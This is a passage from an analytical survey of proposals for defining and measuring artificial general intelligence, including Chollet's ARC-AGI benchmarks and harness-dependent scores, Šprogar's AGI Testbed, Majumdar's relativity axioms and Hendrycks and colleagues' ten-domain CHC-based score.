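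Because of this objection, the score cannot be treated as absolute. The objection is weaker against a test whose designers choose one ordinary reference machine and publish it in advance, since they cannot then tailor the machine to a favoured agent. Their choice would still be partly arbitrary, like the choice of questions in any exam.

Bennett's alternative builds on Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. It treats software, hardware and environment as one system. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some more. The definition also covers how much data and energy a system needs to adapt, so a machine that learns a job from ten examples has an advantage over one that needs ten million. Bennett also questions whether simplicity is the best guide to generalisation. In experiments on binary arithmetic,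 systems that chose the least restrictive rule consistent with the requirements generalised 110–500% better than those that chose the simplest, though this is a narrow basis for a general claim.

His threshold for AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

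This avoids the arbitrary weights but often gives no answer. If one system can do everything another can except tie a shoelace, neither counts as more adaptable, however many additional tasks the first can do. Agents A and B in the example above could not be ranked if "completing" a task meant earning at least 0.5. Current AI systems have uneven abilities, so this would be common. The threshold also compares the machine with a person again, and Bennett does not specify which scientist or which experiments would decide whether a machine meets it.

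### The twelve requirements of the AGI Testbed

A different approach is to look for properties that any generally intelligent system must have, and to reject systems that lack one. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes twelve, with a free set of tests called the AGI Testbed. The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals that have no meaning outside the test, and has to predict the next one. Šprogar avoids language because a system might handle words well without any grasp of what they refer to. The requirements, in shortened form, are:

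1. Uninformed start: every copy begins in the same state, without knowledge of its environment.
2. Determinism: the same history of inputs always leads to the same state.
3. Trace: every input leaves a permanent trace that eventually shows in behaviour.
4. Time: the order of inputs matters.
5. Refractory period: the system can learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row, because a neuron cannot fire again immediately.
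6. Saturation: the system eventually meets sequences that it can no longer learn, but it can always learn a permitted sequence of two inputs.
7. Temporal adaptability: after learning one rhythm, it can learn a longer one.
8. Content sensitivity: some sequences take longer to learn than others of the same length.
9. Context sensitivity: learning time also depends on what the system has experienced before.
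10. Denoising: it can recognise a familiar sequence with one wrong bit and predict what follows.
11. Generalisation: it can apply a rule to an input it has never seen.
12. Real-time liveness: each update takes a limited time, however long the system's history.

The test for generalisation is typical. The system sees several patterns that move one position to the right at each step and then stop. It then sees a new pattern and must predict that it will also move right. An untrained copy must fail to predict this, which is meant to show that the correct prediction came from the training.

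A system has to pass all twelve tests, most of which run 5,000 times with no failures allowed. Šprogar requires all twelve because specialised programs can meet the requirements one at a time. He presents the requirements as necessary because he believes that higher intelligence develops from learning to predict raw signals. They are not sufficient, since a system could meet all of them and still be unable to reason or use language.

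Šprogar built a system that passes all twelve tests but, by his own account, is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. It combines a small neural network with some statistics and a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts, and he tuned it until it passed. A pass is therefore meaningful only if the developers did not know the tests, and he knows of no such pass. The tests have been public since April 2025, so it will be increasingly hard to verify that developers did not know them.

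Failing a requirement shows that a system lacks general intelligence only if that requirement is necessary, and Šprogar's argument for necessity is weak. He writes that a non-intelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute his hypothesis, but it would show only that the requirements are insufficient, which he already accepts. Only a generally intelligent system that violates at least one requirement would refute the claim that they are all necessary.

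People may be such a system. Šprogar concedes that nothing with a fixed amount of memory can satisfy the trace requirement exactly, which, taken literally, would rule out human brains. He also notes that adults do not start uninformed. The refractory requirement is odd for a different reason, since a system fails it if it can learn a signal that stays on for two steps. It is hard to see why being able to learn more should disqualify a system from general intelligence.

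Large language models conflict with the assumption behind the uninformed start because they acquire most of their knowledge before the test begins. They may also violate the trace requirement when earlier text drops out of their context window, the limited amount of text they can process at once. Both objections concern how the models learn and remember rather than how many tasks they can do, so someone who defines AGI by its abilities has little reason to accept them.

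### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the search for an absolute measure is hopeless. He says that the statement "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time.

Once these are fixed, a system is an AGI if it satisfies nine axioms, five of which form the core. Breadth requires the system to reach a set standard on most tasks drawn from the distribution. Adaptivity requires it to become competent at a new task after limited practice, and transfer requires earlier tasks to help with later ones. Compositionality requires that a system that can do two tasks separately can usually combine them without needing vastly more resources. Robustness requires that small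 changes to a task rarely reduce performance much. The other four axioms require autonomy in pursuing goals, skill with tools, accurate confidence in its own success, and respect for constraints such as safety rules.

Not all of these axioms are obvious requirements for general intelligence. The tool axiom requires that tools improve the system's average performance by a set amount. A system that was already nearly perfect without tools would fail because it could not improve by that much.

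Majumdar's central theorem is that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not another. To prove it, he takes a task the system does well and one it does badly, and puts all the probability on each in turn. The proof is not quite complete, because other axioms require that practice or tools would help, and doing well at a single task does not guarantee this. But the theorem's main point is sound, and Legg and Hutter's measure illustrates it. Their weights act as a distribution of tasks, and swapping the reference machine in the example changed the distribution and therefore the winner.

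Majumdar's next claim, that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's generality, goes further than his proof, which requires a change larger than the failure rate that the breadth axiom tolerates. If the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%, moving 3% of the probability to the hardest tasks would raise its failure rate to 5% at most, and it would still pass. An arbitrarily small change can destroy generality only if the system is already at the limit.

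He also shows that if a system must do well under every possible task distribution, its guaranteed performance is no better than its result on its worst task, because one of those distributions contains only that task. The result is correct, but it applies only to claims of generality over all distributions. The proof concerns the choice of tasks, unlike the impossibility results about rules for combining scores.

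Majumdar argues that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no computer program could examine the description of any agent and always determine correctly whether it is an AGI, even with the distribution fixed. He relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about their behaviour. It follows, he says, that an AI system could not reliably certify itself or its successors as AGI.

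However, Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester can in principle run the agent on each one until it finishes or exhausts the budget, then check the results against the axioms. This might take an enormous amount of computation, but Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

Practical tests do not need a universal certifier, because they examine one system at a time and rely on statistical evidence. If a tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from a stated distribution and the system succeeds on 970, its true success rate is probably between about 96% and 98%. That result is good evidence of breadth under that distribution but does not prove breadth under any other.

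The relativity result matters more in practice, because few testers can say what distribution their tasks represent. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used no random sampling. Without random sampling, a tester has no statistical basis for extending a score of 97% beyond the items on the test to office work, science or "most cognitive tasks".

Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive a category error. That criticism is fair when a forecaster names a year but no test, but the bet between Marcus and Brundage specifies its tasks, deadline and judges. People can disagree about whether those tasks amount to AGI, yet the prediction is clear enough for the bet to be settled.

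## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

François Chollet accepts that generality is always relative to a set of tasks, and he chooses the tasks that matter to people. Within that set, he wants to know how much help a system needs to learn a new task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) presents an argument for this approach, a formula, and a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI, has had three versions, and AI systems have scored above 85% on each.

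### Why Chollet distrusts skill

Chollet observes that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, with abilities they could also have used to learn many other things. The same reasoning doesn't work for machines, because developers can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to learn.

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in prior knowledge. If an engineer solves an IQ test question and writes a program that outputs the solution, only the engineer has shown intelligence. Developers can also make a system skilled by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every game situation it has seen along with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game while barely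 generalising.

His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who were not champions to find reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet concludes that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. The tasks must be new to both the system and its developers, since a developer who knows a task can build the solution into the system.

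Chollet also argues that the tasks must come from human life. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems, so a measure has to favour some problems. People are specialists too, good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at an absolute scale and would compare machines directly with people.

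The argument gives good reasons to distrust skill as evidence of intelligence in machines, but it does not establish that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that intelligence reduces entirely to efficient learning but accepts that such learning is a sign of it. Chollet himself offers his definition as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition.

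### The formula in words

Chollet's formula for a system's intelligence, in slightly simplified notation, is

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

where the sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to the required standard. The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value that the tester places on reaching that level. A tester interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people.
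- p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training. A system that only sometimes reaches the standard loses credit here.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system cannot get from its initial state and the simplest program that handles all the training examples.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
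- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A slow learner, which needs the same information several times, accumulates a larger total.

Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard, both with a generalisation difficulty (GD) of 0.6 and priors (P) of 0.1. The faster learner needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The slower one needs 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. By this measure, the faster learner is twice as intelligent on this task. A third system, whose programmers built in a complete strategy, plays just as well but scores zero because it doesn't have to generalise.

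Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet defines GD, P and E by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, the same quantity that makes Legg and Hutter's measure uncomputable. This is a particular problem for language models. The formula barely penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to a task, so a model's score would depend on how much of its vast training is relevant, which nobody can measure exactly.

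### How an ARC puzzle works

ARC is Chollet's practical substitute for the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, that follow an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. This is a much-reduced version of one of Chollet's puzzles, with grids only one cell wide or high:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (a row) | red, black, black, black, blue | black, black, black, red, blue |
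| Example 2 (a row) | blue, black, black, red | blue, red, black, black |
| Test (a column, from the top) | red, black, black, blue | ? |

Most people will see a red object that moves towards a blue one until they touch, and will answer black, black, red, blue. A program that learned "slide red along the row" would fit both examples but fail the test. Chollet uses the term "generalisation difficulty" for this difference between fitting the examples and handling the new case.

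Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, with 3.3 examples on average. In the original version, the solver had three attempts and every cell had to be correct. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with. This is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fair.

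The 2019 collection had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept private so that developers could not prepare for them. His human baseline was that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. This shows that the puzzles are solvable but does not give a typical human score.

### What the puzzles leave unmeasured

ARC's score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which does not measure efficiency. ARC limits experience by giving every solver the same few examples, but it cannot measure what a system knew beforehand. A program that has practised on a million similar puzzles gets the same credit for a solution as one with no previous exposure to coloured grids. Chollet tried to prevent such practice by writing most of the puzzles by hand, in a style that is hard to generate automatically.

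He also acknowledged that he had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle required, and no evidence that a good score predicted success at anything else. Some puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He called his hopes for what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative", and compared them with Allen Newell's failed hopes for chess machines.

Even Chollet's formula omits computing power, time and energy, though he mentions them as possible additions. The omission became important as scores rose. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

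### Three versions and their saturation

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) traces the early scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry solved 21% of the private puzzles in 2020, the record was 30% by 2023, and the winner in 2024 reached 53.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 new puzzles of similar difficulty. That run used about $346,000 of computing, or $3,460 per puzzle. Another run scored 75.7% for about $20 per puzzle.

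ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles more complex because the first version was close to saturation. The new puzzles were hard for AI systems only briefly. IntuitionLabs lists no system above 5% in early 2025, but gives 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro that December. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% in the 2025 competition, which restricts computing power. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

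ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of the unfamiliar turn-based games mentioned earlier, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. In the earlier versions, the solver receives examples and must produce a grid. The new format is closer to one Chollet suggested in 2019, in which a solver would request new cases and receive feedback until it could answer reliably, and would be scored on how much feedback it needed.

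ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting actions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If that median is 40, a system that takes 80 actions has solved the level but learned it less efficiently than a person. The baseline is somewhat stricter than the typical person's performance, since it leaves out everyone who failed the level. Only actions count, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

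In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Within about five months of the launch, GPT-6 Astra had reached the 62.7% and 99.9% mentioned earlier.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A model plays an ARC-AGI-3 game through a long series of requests, and the two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using it. Suppose the model works out on move 12 that a green tile opens a door, but writes down only where the tile is. On move 13, it may have to rediscover what the tile does if it is in the standard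 harness, but with the adapter it can continue from its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes testing the older GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

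ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The headline score of 62.7% in the standard harness came from the "max" level, while the 99.9% with the adapter came from "high". At "max", Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter. Its scores with the adapter were at least 96.7% at every level, even "none", whereas in the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

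By December, newer models had shown the same pattern. The December figures below are from Faisal, who gives no adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not given |

The 99.9% score is the fairer one for comparing the model with people, because the adapter gives the model a memory of its own earlier thoughts, which every human player had, and no information about the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead treats the gap between the two scores as a reason to discount the higher one. But the standard harness also affects the score, which reflects how well a model takes notes as well as how well it learns. The standard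 harness is better for comparing companies' models with one another, because they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too.

With the adapter at "max" effort, Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could complete the games. By Chollet's standard this is the strongest result in the series, because it concerns how much experience a system needs. However, it covers only experience within the game. How much Astra's training had prepared it for such games is unknown, so the priors in Chollet's formula remain unmeasured.

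### Did o3 only try many combinations?

Pfister and Jud argue that o3 scored 87.5% on the first version through computing power and existing knowledge rather than intelligence. They point out that every rule combines operations from a small, known set, such as recolouring, mirroring or moving an object until it touches another, and that a solver can check any candidate rule against the examples before answering. It can therefore try combinations until one fits.

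Few problems outside mathematics and puzzles let a system try many solutions until one works. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver cannot try out a hundred ways of taking a corner. Pfister and Jud add that the hardest part of a real problem is often finding a useful way to describe it. Someone planning a journey, for example, first has to decide to treat it as a trade-off between time and money, whereas an ARC puzzle comes with its description.

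The number of possible sequences helps show how far this objection applies. With 50 operations, there are 125,000 sequences of three, which a computer can check quickly, but about 98 quadrillion sequences of ten. Trying them all soon becomes impractical, so a solver needs some way to judge which combinations are promising. The dispute is largely about whether that ability should be called intelligence.

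Pfister and Jud based their explanation on o3's costs and on Chollet's description of it as searching through an enormous number of possible programs, without examining o3 itself. The costs only partly support their explanation. Spending about 170 times as much per puzzle raised o3's score by 12 points, but the cheaper run had already beaten the 2024 competition winner by 22 points. Most of the score did not depend on the extra spending, but this does not refute their explanation, because a $20 run can still include a lot of trial and error.

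Case and Danger later tested how well search works without a language model. Their program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for combinations of operations and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. So a search that uses little compute can solve some puzzles even in this harder version of the test, and a larger search might solve more.

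One reply to Pfister and Jud is that trying, checking and correcting are part of intelligence. Many of the best systems of 2025 used a "refinement loop", in which the system proposes a solution, tests it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. ARC Prize (2025) even wrote that "refinement is intelligence". This is a reasonable answer to the charge of blind guessing, because a solver that learns from each failure is doing more than trying every option on a list. It does not answer the point about coffee machines and cars, where every failed attempt has consequences.

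The cost of search has also fallen sharply. The competitions allow a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. The entry almost equaled o3's score at a tiny fraction of the price, and its puzzles were harder than o3's.

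But these figures leave out the cost of preparing a system. Pfister and Jud note that some competitors in 2024 trained their systems on large numbers of artificially generated puzzles, which the benchmark did not count against them. Chollet's argument that developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data thus applies to his own test. A correct grid also does not prove that a system has learned a rule it can use again. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1 to test whether models can apply the rule they have inferred to closely related problems.

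Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 address more of the objection than a fall in the cost of search does. The player isn't told the goal or given a list of operations, and every trial in the game uses an action. A system that tried everything would need many more actions than a person, but Astra needed fewer than a person. In a separate harness that let it write and run code, Astra built software for individual games. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to model the patrols and another to check the model's predictions against what happened. Pfister and Jud had argued that simulating a problem in advance works only when its conditions are already known. Astra learned the conditions by playing, then used its model of them to plan.

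It did so in worlds where the rules never change and mistakes have minor consequences. Success there is weaker evidence of how it would perform on tasks where a first mistake can be expensive or dangerous.

### Testing systems in randomly generated worlds

Pfister and Jud want to replace ARC with a far more varied test. They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. They would place each system in, say, ten simulated worlds that it knows nothing about. In one, it might control a robot on Mars and have to build shelter for astronauts. In another, it might have an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and have to produce a certain chemical element. No system would enter the same world twice, so it could not rely on what it had learned there. Testers could start with simpler worlds and make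 them harder as systems improved.

In this proposal, Pfister and Jud abandon Chollet's human frame of reference, which brings them closer to Legg and Hutter. They think that relying on core knowledge builds a narrow human view into the test, and that AI could be useful in domains where human intuitions fail, such as the world of bacteria.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet had already objected to tests whose tasks all come from one fixed program, because developers can work out how the program operates and build a system that suits it but has no broad ability to learn. He preferred a "teacher" program that keeps learning, draws on an outside source such as the real world, and adjusts its tasks to the system under test. Pfister and Jud concede that their worlds would still resemble one another somewhat, since people have to imagine them and computers have to run them. They suggest taking training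 time into account and requiring systems to be compact, which would make it harder to prepare for every kind of world.

Their proposal also lacks a scoring rule. They do not specify how to measure diversity or how to weigh speed in one world against success in another. Without human players there would be no baseline, and in a four-dimensional universe people might score close to zero. A test free of human assumptions can still give results that nobody knows how to interpret, as in the earlier experiment where a simple learning algorithm matched university staff and students in artificial environments.

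### After saturation

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each version of its benchmark tests this only indirectly, by targeting something that is easy for people and hard for current AI, so a high score shows that one particular gap has closed. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It repeated this when it published Astra's results, on the day OpenAI released the model, and added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but noted that the games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

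The warning follows from the foundation's own definition, because "any skill a human can" includes skills that people learn over months or years, such as a trade, a language, or how to run a meeting. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes, and participants in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. Systems that learn short games efficiently may well learn jobs efficiently too, but testing this would require comparing the same systems on both. Chollet asked for this kind of evidence in 2019.

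ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can invent new ideas as well as apply known ones. This will be harder to score than the earlier versions. Scorers of those versions can check whether a grid is right or count actions, but a test of invention needs a way to recognise good answers that its designers had not thought of.

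## Scoring a system on ten human cognitive abilities

ARC-AGI tests only the ability to work out new rules from a few examples or trials. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed testing the whole range of human mental abilities instead. In *A Definition of AGI*, they define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth of ability. They score systems from 0% to 100% against this definition, and a system has to reach 100% to count as an AGI.

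### From human intelligence tests to ten domains

The scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for the theory comes from correlations between people's scores on different tests. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, history, mental rotation and maze tracing. People with large vocabularies tend to know more history, and people who are good at rotating shapes tend to be good at mazes, but scores on the first two tests are less strongly correlated with scores on the last two. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, a psychologist would infer two broad abilities and might call them knowledge and visual processing.

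Carroll published a survey of factor-analytic studies in 1993. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the result as a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow abilities at the base. Versions of this hierarchy differ in how many abilities they include. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) lists nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones.

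Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though they refer readers to its critics. They derive ten domains from it, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
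| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
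| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The domains adapt 13 broad CHC abilities, merging three of them into "speed". They also include items with no obvious place in a human test, such as how natural the system's voice sounds (2%). Another item is image generation, although the paper acknowledges that people usually need tools to produce a complicated picture.

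### How a system earns its points

On-the-spot reasoning has five subtests.

| Subtest | Weight | Required result for full marks | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2% | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2% |
| Induction | 4% | 90th percentile among people on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 2% |
| Theory of mind | 2% | 87.5% on one benchmark (FANToM) and 85.4% on another (ToMBench) | 2% |
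| Planning | 1% | 90% on two benchmarks, one of which includes planning trips | 1% |
| Adaptation | 1% | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0% |

A Raven's matrix is a grid of patterns with one missing, and the solver must find the rule and pick the pattern that completes the grid. The system takes the test twice, once with the patterns described in words and once with images. On each version, it scores 0% below the 50th percentile, 1% from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2% at the 90th or above. A system at the 95th percentile in words and the 60th in images would score 3% in total.

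Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know or believe. In one question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know this. In the card-sorting test, the player has to discover a sorting rule from feedback alone and notice when it changes without warning.

A system that reaches 86% on the logic questions earns the deduction points, provided that the grader finds no sign of memorised answers. A system must also reach the required results in theory of mind and planning to earn the points for those abilities, but a grader could still withhold them.

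Hendrycks and colleagues relate Chollet's original puzzles to the induction subtest and ARC-AGI-3 to the adaptation subtest. Together, the two subtests make up 5% of the score. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would bear most directly on the adaptation subtest, which is worth 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasoning no extra weight because, although it strongly predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests, it may not do so for AI systems.

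Long-term memory storage has three parts. Associative memory, worth 4%, covers linking names to faces or voices, following a user's preferences without reminders, and carrying out a procedure the system was taught earlier. Meaningful memory, worth 3%, covers the gist of stories, films and past conversations. Verbatim memory, also worth 3%, covers exact recall of short texts, sets of items and visual designs.

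The tests put a delay between giving the system information and asking about it. In one, the system reads a 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. In another, the user mentions a new body weight, and a week's worth of experiences later asks for a body mass index calculation to see whether the system uses the new figure. In a third, the system must recall at least 18 words from a list of 20, and no more than a tenth of the words it gives may be wrong. The questions always come in a new session, with search and other external tools switched off. Keeping earlier reasoning available within a single game, as the adapter did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, would not help on these tests.

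### What the 57% reflects

GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points more than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of these points, and vision and hearing for another 10, because GPT-4 was credited with no ability to handle images or sound. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Neither model earned any points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). Those points require an error rate below 5% on a set of factual questions answered without web search.

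In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the project had published no score for a 2026 model. Results from other benchmarks cannot replace the missing scores. AGI Society noted in September that some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence had no direct evaluation for GPT-6 Astra.

The zeros for memory storage show that neither model could form lasting memories by itself to a useful standard. The blog post *Continual Learning* takes them to mean that the field has made no progress towards systems that keep learning after training, but the scores are too coarse to show this. A model that remembered half of a word list after two days would still get no credit for it, and a model that kept good notes could not use them.

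### A list of tasks that anyone may grade

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is a capability-based test, which they insist is neither a dataset nor an automatic evaluation. It specifies tasks, gives examples, and leaves graders to decide whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, since a system may solve a dataset without being able to do the task in general. Graders who suspect contamination should rephrase the questions or write similar ones.

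The advantage is that the definition remains usable when its benchmarks become too easy. If models get nearly every question right on a logic test, graders can use a new set of questions to test deduction. The disadvantage is that scores depend on the grader. For example, one task is to have a conversation on a topic of interest, and the grader decides whether it flowed naturally. The authors accept that different people may arrive at different totals, and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. Such disagreements could easily change a total by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

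Anyone may grade a system, but outsiders cannot reproduce every part of the published scores. The induction subtest used two private sets of Raven's matrices. Keeping the puzzles private protects them from contamination, but other graders have to use different ones and may get different percentiles.

The definition leaves out physical skills because it is meant to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's sensors and motors. For tasks that require movement, such as closing browser tabs, the system may use a virtual mouse. The definition also leaves out economic value because a narrow technology can earn billions of dollars, as the iPhone has. The test covers the abilities of one educated person, not the combined expertise of all educated people, and the score does not predict how many jobs AI will automate.

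### Workarounds for missing abilities

A model that cannot form new long-term memories may still appear to remember its user if its developer saves every conversation and puts the whole record into the model's context window at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area, here a huge working memory, covers for a weakness in another, long-term storage. They object that rereading everything is slow and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters in response to experience.

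Search can hide a model's inability to recall facts reliably from its training. It can also hide a gap the authors consider more serious, the lack of a lasting memory of the model's own experiences, such as what a client said last Tuesday. A search engine for public facts does not provide that memory.

This argument justifies testing without tools, but the line between an ability and a workaround is hard to draw. The authors ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which it may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This could also be called a workaround, since the model uses writing to make up for what it cannot work out in a single step. They also allow search for questions about current affairs, because a model's fixed training data does not cover recent events.

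An assistant with a well-organised file of notes could complete every task in the memory tests, recognising faces, retelling stories and applying procedures after a month. It would still score zero, because graders have to take the file away. Examiners forbid notes in human memory tests for the same reason, to find out what the person remembers. This rule is sensible for diagnosing a weakness but less convincing for deciding whether a system has an adult's versatility, since adults also use written notes such as diaries. Publishing one score with tools and one without, much as ARC Prize does for its two harnesses, would show how much a system depends on its notes and how well it performs with them.

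### Does a theory of human differences fit machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ. If all adults have an ability to roughly the same degree, their scores on it don't differ, so factor analysis cannot detect it, however important it is. For example, a test of telling cups from dogs would reveal no factor, because nearly all sighted adults can do it. A theory built this way may therefore miss abilities that people take for granted and machines lack. The paper's additions to the theory reduce this risk, but only for weaknesses that were already known, such as hallucination.

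*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compares results from more than 80 models with a classification of human abilities and finds that abilities that are similar in people do not necessarily cluster in models.

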